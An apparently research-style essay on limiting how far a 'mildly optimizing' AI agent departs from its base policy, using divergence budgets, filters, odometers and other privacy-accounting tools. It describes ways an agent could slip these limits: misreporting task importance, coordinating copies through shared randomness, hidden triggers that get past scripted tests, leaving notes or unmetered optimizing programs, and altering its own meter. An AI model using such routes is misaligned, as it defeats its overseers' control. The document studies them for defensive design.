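The 1/t² rule is a poor choice for a long life because it gives most of the budget to the earliest episodes, where each extra nat does least good. But any rule that makes a finite budget last forever must shrink the shares towards zero, so the agent becomes harder and harder to distinguish from its base policy.

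Tasks also differ in how much optimization can improve their results. If the value of a task's results has standard deviation σ, an allowance of k nats improves it by σ√(2k), and the total improvement is greatest when each task's share is proportional to σ². Suppose σ is ten times as large for 10 of the 1,000 requests as for the rest. Each of these 10 should then get 0.50 nats and each of the others 0.005, which makes the total improvement 29% greater than with equal shares.

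I am cautious about this rule, because the tasks where results vary most may also be the ones that could do the most harm. A designer could set a low share for anything that touches the shutdown system, however valuable the task, and leave unrelated spreadsheet work out of the lifetime total. Someone other than the agent would have to classify the tasks, because otherwise the agent could get a larger share by describing a routine request as important.

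### Why both caps are needed

An agent with only a lifetime cap can save its allowance for one large departure, and an agent with only a per-episode cap can accumulate small departures without limit. To guard against both, a designer needs both caps. The agent's allowance in any episode is then the smaller of the per-episode cap and what remains of the lifetime budget.

For example, the company could allow 10 nats over the agent's lifetime and a maximum divergence of 0.1 nats in any one episode. No action would be more than 1.105 times as likely as under the base policy in the same situation. The agent would need at least 100 episodes to use up its budget, which gives people time to notice a pattern. The drawback is that the agent can never do much better than usual, even on an important request. If scores follow a bell curve, it can gain at most about 0.19 standard deviations in one episode.

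Privacy engineers already combine caps in this way. *Big Bird* (2025) is a design for sharing privacy budgets among websites that don't trust one another. It sets a cap for each site that runs queries, a global cap for all of them together, and quotas so that no single site can exhaust the global budget. A company whose departments share one agent might need quotas too, because otherwise one department could use up the lifetime budget on trivial requests and leave the others with only the base policy.

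### Filters and odometers

A designer may not want to fix every share of the budget in advance. Whitehouse and colleagues give the example of an analyst who learns from earlier results that only one more computation is needed. The analyst should then be able to use all the remaining budget on it. But advanced composition assumes that the number of steps and the cap on each are fixed at the start.

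A short program in *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) shows how a single run can understate a program's privacy loss. The program runs one private query with ε = 1. If the answer is above 5, it runs the next query with ε = 1; otherwise it uses an ε of one trillion. A run with a first answer above 5 therefore records a total ε of only 2, although the program as a whole guarantees almost no privacy.

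Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this situation. A *filter* halts the process before a preset total is exceeded. An *odometer* reports a running upper bound on what has been spent so far, with no preset total. Their simplest filter, applied to a mild agent, works as follows:

1. Fix the lifetime budget B and set the running total S to zero.
2. Before each episode, choose a cap ε on its maximum divergence, using anything that has happened so far.
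3. If S + ε is greater than B, halt.
4. Otherwise run the episode under that cap, add ε to S, and go back to step 2.

This is valid because the log-ratio in each episode is at most that episode's cap, however the cap was chosen. The log-ratio of the whole history is therefore at most the sum of the caps, which never exceeds B. The rule also works for quantilizers, and S by itself is a valid odometer.

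We can't do the same with the advanced bound. That bound is lower because positive and negative log-ratios partly cancel, but someone who can choose when to stop can stop just after a run of positive ones. Suppose each episode raises or lowers an agent's total log-ratio by 0.1. After any number of episodes fixed in advance, the total is rarely many standard deviations above its expected value. But if the agent keeps going, the total is certain to exceed its expected value by any given number of standard deviations eventually. An agent that switched to its base policy at that moment would always finish above the bound. Rogers and colleagues use a stopping rule like this to prove that no odometer can match the advanced bound at every length.

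A filter can come much closer. Rogers and colleagues gave one with the same rate of growth as advanced composition but larger constants, and Whitehouse and colleagues later removed almost all of that loss. Their filter keeps a running total V of the squared caps instead of S. In step 3, it first adds the next ε² to V and then halts if

V/2 + √(2V ln(1/δ)) > B,

where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose every cap is 0.1, δ is 10^−6 and the budget is just over 21.6 nats. The simple filter halts after 216 episodes, the 2016 advanced filter after about 540, and the newer one after 1,000. A plan fixed in advance would also get 1,000 under advanced composition. Like advanced composition, this filter gives a quantilizer no saving.

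To see why knowing the total helps, let M be the amount by which the log-ratio so far exceeds its expected value. For any fixed λ above zero, the average of exp(λM − λ²V/2) never rises above 1, even if the caps depend on earlier results. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So except with probability δ, at every moment,

M ≤ ln(1/δ)/λ + λV/2.

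Plotted against V, this limit is a straight line. A filter caps V at a known maximum, so we can choose the λ that makes the line lowest at that maximum, where it equals √(2V ln(1/δ)). The V/2 in the halting rule covers the expected value. With an odometer, we don't know in advance what V will be when the agent stops, so no single line is best.

The same reasoning gives a filter for exponentially weighted agents, though nobody seems to have published it. Let β be the strength of optimization in each episode and V the sum of β² over all episodes. The agent should halt before any episode that would push V/8 + √(V ln(1/δ)/2) above B. With β = 0.1, a budget of 9.6 nats lasts for 1,000 episodes, the same number as when every β was fixed in advance.

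Whitehouse and colleagues offer three odometers, which make different compromises. The filter odometer is the straight line above, the mixture odometer averages over many such lines, and the stitched odometer joins pieces that are each suited to a different range. If we tune the filter odometer for 1,000 episodes and choose reasonable settings for the other two, the readings for an agent with caps of 0.1 nats are:

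| Episodes | Advanced bound, length fixed in advance | Filter odometer | Mixture odometer | Stitched odometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| 10,000 | 103 | 141 | 107 | 112 |

None of the three bounds is tightest throughout, because one that is tight early has to be looser later. For the first ten episodes, simple addition gives a tighter bound than any of them, with a total of 1.0.

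An odometer suits a supervisor who wants to decide month by month whether an agent should continue. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) confirms that an odometer's reading can serve as a privacy guarantee after the fact, though this is less clear for odometers based on Rényi divergence. An odometer doesn't stop the agent by itself, so a company with a firm limit needs a filter.

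### When exact accounting fails

Both filters summarize each episode by a single number, its cap, which wastes some of the budget. Privacy software can instead keep the full probability distribution of the losses and combine these distributions exactly. However, a filter that does this for the steps chosen so far and halts when the result exceeds the budget can fail. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) prove this independently.

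Here is an invented example. A designer wants the chance of a lifetime log-ratio above 3 nats to be at most 10%. In the first episode the agent's log-ratio is +1 with probability 73% and −1 with probability 27%. It then chooses between two ways of handling the second episode:

| Plan for the second episode | Large log-ratio | Chance of it | Chance of exceeding 3 nats in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the long shot | 4.5 | 10% | 10% |
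| Always take the moderate risk | 2.5 | 13% | 9.5% |
| Moderate risk after +1, long shot after −1 | 2.5 or 4.5 | 13% or 10% | 12.2% |

A filter that checks only the choices the agent actually made would approve the last plan, because each choice would pass if the agent made it regardless of the first result. The failure comes from adjusting the risk to earlier results.

Regehr and colleagues show that exact accounting is safe for every possible budget only if the available options, including all their combinations, can be ranked from least to most revealing. The options here can't be ranked, because the long shot is worse in one respect and the moderate risk is worse in another. Gaussian noise of varying strength satisfies the condition, but Tran and colleagues find that exact accounting can fail for a standard mechanism in private machine learning, in which each training step uses a random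 sample of the records.

For a broad class of queries, Regehr and colleagues prove that this failure makes the true privacy parameters worse than intended by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. They also describe valid filters that replace the budget after each query with a smaller one, chosen so that the new budget and the query together never exceed the old budget. One version allows about π/2 times as many simple queries as an earlier filter of its type. For a mild agent, though, simple addition is probably the sensible starting point, since an accounting error could be more dangerous than a budget that runs out early.

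### When the budget runs out

A database has to stop answering when its privacy budget runs out. In DDUO, a Python library, the program ends with an error if the next query would exceed the filter's limit. A mild agent can continue by following its base policy exactly. Each of those choices has a log-ratio of zero, so the lifetime total stays where it is, however long the agent works. (This assumes that the base policy has the agent's memory. If the comparison is with a base policy that starts afresh, the agent must also stop reading its notes.)

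But the base policy takes over in a situation that the agent has already changed. Suppose that, working alone, the base policy would install a complicated new shutdown scheme in one lifetime out of 10,000, then mismanage it and cause a blackout in half of those lifetimes, for a risk of one in 20,000 from this cause. An agent with 10 nats can use 9.2 of them to install the scheme in every lifetime, then leave the base policy in charge. Half of all lifetimes now end in a blackout, even though the agent stopped optimizing long before it happens.

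This is consistent with the guarantee, since 10 nats allows a factor of 22,000, but it means a designer should test the base policy in the situations an optimizing agent is likely to leave behind. If the base policy imitates engineers, its training data may include very few examples of them maintaining software this unusual.

Running out of budget in the middle of a task is worse. Suppose that replacing a protection scheme takes eight steps, each capped at 0.1 nats, and the agent has 0.5 nats left. The budget could run out after five steps, with the old scheme off and the new one unfinished, and the base policy may be unable to complete it. Whitehouse and colleagues' filter counts each step before the agent takes it, and a designer can do the same for whole tasks. The agent would then begin the replacement only if it had 0.8 nats for all eight steps, plus a reserve for undoing the work if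 it took longer than expected.

Letting the agent use a fixed fraction of the remaining budget each time also avoids a sudden stop, because its behaviour gradually approaches the base policy's. Some tasks may still need a person to take over, since switching the agent off isn't always safe, as in the example of the half-finished protection scheme.

The last part of the budget deserves close inspection because an agent that ranks its options by lifetime score gains most by preparing for the time when it can no longer optimize. For instance, it could leave a note that the base policy will follow. The company also has a reason to interfere when the budget runs out, since its agent has just become less useful and a fresh copy would have a full budget.

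### Who keeps the meter

The meter in DDUO runs inside the program whose privacy losses it records. Abuah and colleagues assume an "honest but fallible" programmer, because Python lets a malicious one bypass the checks and read the sensitive data directly. The assumption is reasonable for a statistician who wants to avoid mistakes, but not for an agent whose score would rise with a larger budget, particularly one that can write code. The meter should therefore run on a system the agent can't change, ideally in the same trusted program that draws the agent's actions.

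How much the meter must deduct from the budget depends on the information it receives. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) distinguishes three levels of information: the plan fixed before the start, the procedures chosen along the way, and the actual results. It proves that each step up can allow arbitrarily more releases under the same guarantee. In one of its constructions, each round has only a small chance of any privacy loss. A filter with access to the results can continue until a loss occurs, while one without them has to stop much sooner in case a loss has already happened.

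Taylor and colleagues warn that some natural stopping rules based on the loss so far don't preserve privacy, because the decision to stop depends on what the results revealed. This problem arises when the guarantee includes an allowance δ. One rule avoids it by halting whenever the actual log-ratio so far, plus the cap on the next episode, would exceed B. Every possible history then ends with a log-ratio of at most B, so the guarantee needs no δ.

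Suppose the agent's log-ratio moves up or down by 0.1 each episode and rises by only 0.005 on average. With a budget of 21.6 nats, this rule lets it work for about 4,300 episodes on average, compared with 1,000 under the best of the filters above. The 4,300 figure is an unpublished calculation for this example. A quantilizer still gets 216 episodes, because its log-ratio rises by the full 0.1 every time. The agent can't count on regaining budget through choices that lower its log-ratio, because its average log-ratio in any episode is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment had a meter of this general kind.

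Such a meter needs the exact probabilities that the agent and the base policy each gave to every action. It also needs a record of any runs a developer discarded. It has to keep its total when someone clears the agent's memory or restores its old weights.

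## Resets, refills and copies

Apple's privacy software is an example of a budget that refills on a schedule. In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data from people's devices. Each device randomizes its own data before sending anything. Apple did not publish how much privacy loss it allowed, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by examining the software on a Mac. The limits for the four types of data that Apple had first announced were:

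| Type of data | Loss per item | Items per day | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup Hints (search suggestions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The limit on each item was strict. If someone raised an item's loss setting above 2, the software in effect never sent that item. Each type of data also had a balance, which went down by one whenever the device sent an item. But a maintenance task topped up the balances every day, and the researchers found no limit on the total. After a year, the loss could reach 5,840. (The Mac version really allowed 6 a day, because the links feature didn't seem to work there yet, and an iPhone version allowed 14.)

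Even the daily limit was loose, because unused balance rolled over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then type 20 emoji in ten languages, and the device would send ten that day and ten the next.

### What a daily limit protects

At a loss of 1, a device that answers a yes-or-no question gives the true answer about 73% of the time. Suppose Taro's phone reported once a day whether she dislikes potatoes. One report would leave her neighbour unsure, but the majority answer from 31 reports would be right more than 99% of the time. Each report would be within its limit, but all 31 would be about the same fact.

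Wired reported in September 2017 that Apple disagreed with many of the study's findings. Apple pointed out that users choose whether to take part, and it disputed how far it could link data to a particular person. If an observer can't tell which reports came from Taro's phone, combining them is much harder. In 2022, researchers at Imperial College London showed that an attacker who has one user's randomized reports from several collections can infer what kind of thing that user prefers.

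Apple's undated *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 for both emoji and Lookup Hints, with one emoji donation and two Lookup Hints donations a day. If the 4 applies to each donation, these two features alone allow a combined ε of 12 a day. Apple keeps the data for at most three months and attaches no identifier. It says the aim is to protect "user activity in a given time period". In 2025 Apple extended the method to its Apple Intelligence features, still only for people who share device analytics. MacStories reports that Apple now polls devices at random about whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. This should reduce how often any one device answers, but it doesn't cap the device's total number of answers.

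Privacy researchers distinguish *event-level* privacy, which protects a single entry, from *user-level* privacy, which protects everything about one person. Apple's daily limit can give reasonable event-level protection but very little user-level protection. Similarly, a per-episode limit on an agent can restrict how hard it optimizes in each episode but do very little to restrict the total over its lifetime. In *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024) call refreshing a budget "very problematic" because in the worst case, such as when someone reuses the old data, it multiplies the privacy loss by the number of refreshes.

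### When a reset justifies a refill

A mild agent's budget could refill every month, or whenever someone clears its memory. To decide whether that is safe, we can use the *data-processing inequality*. It states that no operation can increase the divergence between two policies, as long as the operation works the same way whichever policy came before it. (Privacy researchers call their version post-processing, and *Online Differentially Private Consistent Clustering* (2026) states it for procedures that keep publishing as new data arrive.)

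The proof is short for maximum divergence. Suppose the agent has kept to a budget of B nats, so no history is more than e^B times as likely under the agent as under the base policy. The agent's probability of being in a given state s after a reset is a sum over all earlier histories of the history's probability times the chance that the reset turns it into s. Each term is at most e^B times the base policy's, so the sum is too. Erasing information therefore never increases the divergence, but it may not reduce it either.

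Now let R be the maximum divergence of whatever remains after the reset, including what people remember. Suppose the agent may then diverge by up to D more nats. If future harm depends only on what remains and on what happens next,

expected future harm under the agent ≤ e^(R + D) × expected future harm under the base policy.

To keep the multiple at e^B, D can be at most B − R, so a refill is justified only to the extent that the effects themselves are gone. The inequality is standard, but nobody seems to have published this use of it for agents. A designer who can't estimate R should assume it equals everything the agent has used so far.

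For example, suppose the agent that maintains the grid's software has a budget of 2.30 nats and uses all of it to loosen a threshold, which the base policy would do one time in ten. How much budget it can get back depends on what happens overnight:

| What happens overnight | Chance that the threshold is loose: agent | Chance that the threshold is loose: base policy | R, in nats | Justified refill |
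|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer wipes the agent's memory | 100% | 10% | 2.30 | 0 |
| Engineers repair nine out of ten loose thresholds | 10% | 1% | 2.30 | 0 |
| Engineers set nine out of ten thresholds afresh, as the base policy would | 19% | 10% | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| Engineers return every threshold to its original setting | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2.30 |

The repairs reduce the danger by making a loose threshold ten times rarer under either policy. But the agent is still ten times as likely as the base policy to leave one behind, so the repairs restore none of the budget. KL divergence nevertheless falls from 2.30 to 0.14 nats, so a designer who used it to refill the budget would wrongly return almost all of it.

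Wiping the agent's memory does justify refilling its budget if the agent spent that budget only on writing to its memory. For example, if it wrote the note about loosening thresholds and nobody had acted on it yet, deleting the note would remove the whole effect.

A discarded simulation justifies a full refill if nothing leaves the simulator, but somebody usually looks at the results. Even a one-word result can carry a large divergence. If the base policy would pass a test one time in 1,000 and the agent always passes, the word "passed" carries 6.9 nats, and the developer may use it to decide what to deploy.

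Restoring a backup returns the files to their state when the backup was made, which may not be their original state. If the agent had used 3 nats by the time of the backup and has used 8 now, the restored files can still reflect up to 3. Emails and decisions outside the machine also remain. The developer remembers earlier runs too, so a developer who restores the backup 20 times and keeps the best result has selected among 20 runs, which can add as much as 3.0 nats.

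If the company resets everything each month and refills the budget, the harm from each month still adds up, but the multiple stays at e^B because nothing from one month can combine with anything from the next.

A developer can also refill a budget by accident, without resetting anything. Suppose the electricity company retrains its base policy every year on recent maintenance records, most of them the agent's own. The original base policy loosened 10% of thresholds, and the agent may at most double that, so it loosens 20%. After retraining, the base policy also loosens 20%, so the agent may loosen 40% the next year and 80% the year after. The agent always stays within a factor of two of its current base policy, but it ends up loosening thresholds eight times as often as the original. The company can avoid this by always measuring divergence from the original base policy.

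### Privacy that expires

Some privacy researchers do treat old data differently. *Private Decayed Sum Estimation under Continual Observation* (2011) starts from the fact that people monitoring a data stream usually care most about recent entries, so they may look only at a window such as the last week or give older entries less weight. Andersson and colleagues add that entries can also become less sensitive with age, since a visit to a website a minute ago may reveal more than one a week ago.

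Their definition allows an entry that is d steps old a privacy loss of ε × g(d), where g never decreases as d grows. A simple method publishes a running count each day with fresh noise. An entry that is d days old has affected d published counts, so its loss is d × ε. A better method adds noise to overlapping stretches of time. A few of these stretches cover all the days since any entry, so the loss grows only with the logarithm of the entry's age. With ε = 0.1, an entry from 1,000 days ago has a loss of 100 under the simple method and about 2.2 under the better one.

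Weaker protection of old entries allows the published counts to be more accurate. The error of the best known method without expiry grows with the square of the logarithm of the stream's length, while the error of Andersson and colleagues' method grows only with the logarithm.

None of this restores privacy already lost. The designer of an expiring guarantee accepts a larger privacy loss on old data because old data matters less. The designer of a mild agent could do the same for effects that lose importance, such as an electricity price forecast for a day that has passed. But a loosened threshold is just as dangerous after ten years, and perhaps more so if everyone has forgotten it.

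An agent's budget can refill over time if the effects of its actions fade. Suppose engineers have a 10% chance each night of resetting the loosened threshold as the base policy would. After 30 nights, the probability that the threshold is loose is 13.8%, compared with 10% under the base policy. R has fallen from 2.30 nats to 0.32, so the agent can get back about 1.98 nats. The refill rate depends on how often engineers actually reset thresholds, which the company can check.

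### A hundred copies with a hundred budgets

Starting a new copy of an agent can have the same effect as a refill. Suppose the company runs 100 copies of its agent, one at each substation, and gives every copy a lifetime cap of 0.69 nats. No copy can then make any outcome more than twice as likely as it is under the base policy. The base policy leaves a substation's threshold loose 10% of the time, and a blackout follows if at least 25 of the 100 thresholds are loose.

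If the base policy ran all the substations, the chance of this would be about 13 in a million. Each copy can raise its own chance of a loose threshold to 20%, and the chance of 25 or more loose thresholds is then about 13%. This makes the blackout about 10,000 times more likely, even though every copy stays within its cap. If all the copies shared one budget of 0.69 nats, the chance would be at most 26 in a million.

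A hundred copies working for one day can use as much budget as one copy working for 100 days with a daily refill. A cap on each copy therefore limits the total only if somebody also limits the number of copies.

The total can even exceed the sum of the caps if the copies coordinate. Suppose they all base their choices on the same random number, so that each one still loosens its threshold 20% of the time, but they all do it together. An inspector who watched one copy would see nothing different. But all 100 thresholds are loose at once 20% of the time, which would happen once in 10^100 attempts under the base policy. The log-ratio for that outcome is about 229 nats, while the caps add up to 69.

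To prevent this, each copy's cap has to hold given everything the other copies have done, and every choice needs a fresh random draw. The sum of the caps is then a valid limit even if the copies communicate. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organization METR, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together.

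### Adding up copies that interact

Privacy researchers study the corresponding problem as *concurrent composition*. An analyst questions several private databases at once and can use an answer from one to choose the next question for another. The usual theorems don't obviously cover this case, because when the analyst returns to the first database, she knows things from the second that the first database's guarantee doesn't cover. Vadhan and Wang (2021) were the first to analyse this, in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*. One of their concerns was that several organizations might hold data on the same people.

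Vadhan and Wang prove that if each of k databases satisfies ε-differential privacy with no allowance δ, the total loss is still at most kε. For agents with caps on maximum divergence, the same kind of bound follows from the earlier argument about whole histories. The joint ratio is the product of the ratios for single choices. We can group those ratios by copy, whatever order the choices came in, so the joint log-ratio is at most the sum of the caps.

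Vadhan and Wang also show that the tighter advanced bound still holds. They prove that a single randomized bit, correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), can imitate any such database to an analyst trying to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. The analyst learns no more than she would from k of these bits, however she mixes her questions.

Their result for databases with an allowance δ was much weaker. With 100 databases, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, their bound on the total δ is about 0.21, which would make the guarantee nearly useless. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) proved that any bound for databases queried one after another also holds when the analyst switches between them. This lowers the total δ in the example to 100 × 10^−6, or one in 10,000.

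All these theorems require each guarantee to hold against someone who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) gives an example of what can otherwise go wrong. A program publishes a random number between 1 and 1/δ, and if the next query is that number, it publishes the whole dataset. Someone who fixed their queries in advance would get the dataset only with probability δ, but someone who reads the number first can get it every time. A copy of an agent with a similar trigger could pass a million scripted tests and still misbehave as soon as another copy repeats its number back to it.

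A company may also start new copies while others are still running. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (Haney, Shoemate and colleagues, 2023) proves that filters and odometers remain valid then. The filter deducts each copy's full cap from the shared budget when the copy starts, so with a budget of 10 nats the company could launch at most 100 copies with caps of 0.1 nats each, even if most of them used little of theirs. A shared meter that recorded each copy's actual choices would waste less of the budget, but every copy would have to check the meter before acting.

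Henzinger and colleagues extend these results to data that change during the analysis, which is closer to a grid where the copies keep altering the software. They also study analyses of separate records, which correspond to copies working on unrelated grids. The usual rule there is that the overall loss is the largest individual loss, not the sum. They prove that with changing data, this rule holds for any number of analyses if δ is zero but can fail if it isn't.

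Such a failure could affect agents. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its limit completely and visibly. Among a million copies, the chance that at least one breaks is about 63%. Someone could wait for that to happen and then send the most sensitive job to the broken copy. A company with many copies should either use limits without any δ or restrict how many copies it starts.

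Many cases lie between one shared grid and a million separate ones. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026) uses a rule for "s-sparse" composition, which gives the bound for s procedures no matter how many are running. If a blackout could depend on at most five copies, the relevant total would be five times the cap.

### Who should hold the budget

A designer could assign the budget to something other than a single copy, but each choice leaves some way for the total to grow:

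| Holder of the budget | How the total can still grow |
|---|---|
| Each run | The developer starts more runs |
| The model, including its copies | The company switches to a new version |
| The model and its successors | A different model works on the same grid |
| The company | Another company's agents affect the same people |
| The task | Somebody splits the task or gives it a new name |
| The people affected | Nobody notices that an action affects them |

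Any thresholds a model loosened stay loose after it is replaced, so the new version should start with whatever remains of the old one's budget. Assigning the budget to the company creates a conflict of interest, because the company benefits from a larger budget and can also raise the limit. For example, Tang and colleagues found that a test version of iOS 11 allowed a daily privacy loss at least 29 units higher than the versions they had studied.

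A privacy budget belongs most naturally to the people in the records, because it protects their information. In an example from Access Now, Bob and Betty each have their own budget for questions about the same students. These separate budgets don't protect Andy if Bob and Betty work together. If both ask for his test score, they can average the two answers to get a better estimate, and by sharing all their answers they can raise the total privacy loss to as much as 20.

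The same reasoning suggests that a budget should be attached to the people or equipment an agent could harm. If two companies' agents worked on one grid, both would draw on that grid's budget, and someone outside both companies would have to keep track of it. According to Tang and colleagues, Dwork and Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" of privacy losses because the total loss across deployments is hard to know. A registry of agents would also have to stop them from acting once the shared budget ran out.

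*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) shows how to track each person's privacy loss separately. Standard accounting counts the worst-case loss for everyone in every analysis, but most people affect most results very little. When an analyst adds up a figure for each person and publishes the sum with Gaussian noise, a person's loss is proportional to the square of their figure. Someone whose figure is a tenth of the maximum uses a hundredth as much of their privacy budget, so they can stay in 100 times as many analyses. When a person's budget runs out, the system leaves their record out of later analyses and continues with everyone else's.

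This has two drawbacks. If too many people drop out, the answers no longer describe the whole group. And because a person's loss depends on their sensitive data, publishing their remaining balance could reveal something about them.

For an agent that serves 1,000 towns, the company could keep a separate budget for each town. A decision about one town's lines would count only against that town's budget, while a change to shared software would count against all of them. When a town's budget ran out, the agent would follow the base policy there but could continue to optimize elsewhere. This would largely answer the objection that a lifetime cap penalizes an agent for doing a lot of unrelated work. With 2.30 nats for each town, the agent could use 2,300 nats in total, and any harm that depends only on decisions about one town would be at most ten times as likely as under the base policy.

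However, separate accounts don't cover harms that combine events in several towns. A blackout that needed weaknesses in 50 towns could draw on 115 nats. The company would therefore need a further cap on everything that affects the connections between towns. It would also have to predict whom each action affects, which is harder than checking which records a query reads.

### Tools and successors that aren't mild

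A mild agent may build something that isn't mild. A satisficer, for example, might build a second agent to maximize paperclips. This needn't involve a second AI system. As *Mild optimization* points out, taking the highest-ranked option is often as easy as picking a random good one, and even a thermostat keeps pushing a room towards its target temperature after the person who installed it has left.

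A quantilizer is less likely to build an optimizing tool if its base policy rarely builds one, but such a tool can still do far more optimizing than the budget records. Suppose that one time in 500, the base policy responds to a maintenance request by writing a program that searches for the best threshold settings but leaves out the engineers' safety constraint. An agent that always writes this program uses 6.2 nats (ln 500) of its budget once. The program then tries a million settings every night for years, and none of that search counts against the budget, because the program's behaviour is part of how the world responds to the agent.

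The guarantee still holds, because the agent makes the program's harm at most 500 times as likely as the base policy does. But the designer needs to know how much harm the base policy causes by writing such programs. A tester who watched the base policy handle 100 requests would have an 82% chance of never seeing it write one.

*Mild optimization* suggests counting the optimizing power of anything an agent builds as the agent's own. For the search program, we could treat each night's choice of settings as the agent's choice. Picking the best of a million candidates is up to 13.8 nats away from picking one at random, so a lifetime budget of 10 nats would rule it out on the first night.

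The drawback is that ordinary software optimizes too. A route planner picks one of the shortest routes out of millions, and nobody objects. Coding agents write search programs as part of normal work, as AlphaEvolve did for many of its mathematical problems. According to *Mild optimization*, a satisficer stays mild if it thinks only in fixed steps that definitely don't maximize and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator, but few customers would pay for such an agent. A more practical rule is to exempt tools that have fixed goals and constraints and that the designer has checked, and to count the output of any other search program against the agent's budget.

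When an agent starts another agent, the company can deduct the new agent's whole allowance from the parent's, using the accounting that Haney and colleagues describe. A parent with 4 nats that gives 1 nat to a helper has 3 left, so the parent and all its descendants stay within the original total. *Mild optimization* also treats building another mild agent as a possible mild solution. But the helper needs a trusted base policy and a meter it can't change, and it has neither if the parent can start it on a computer that the company doesn't control.
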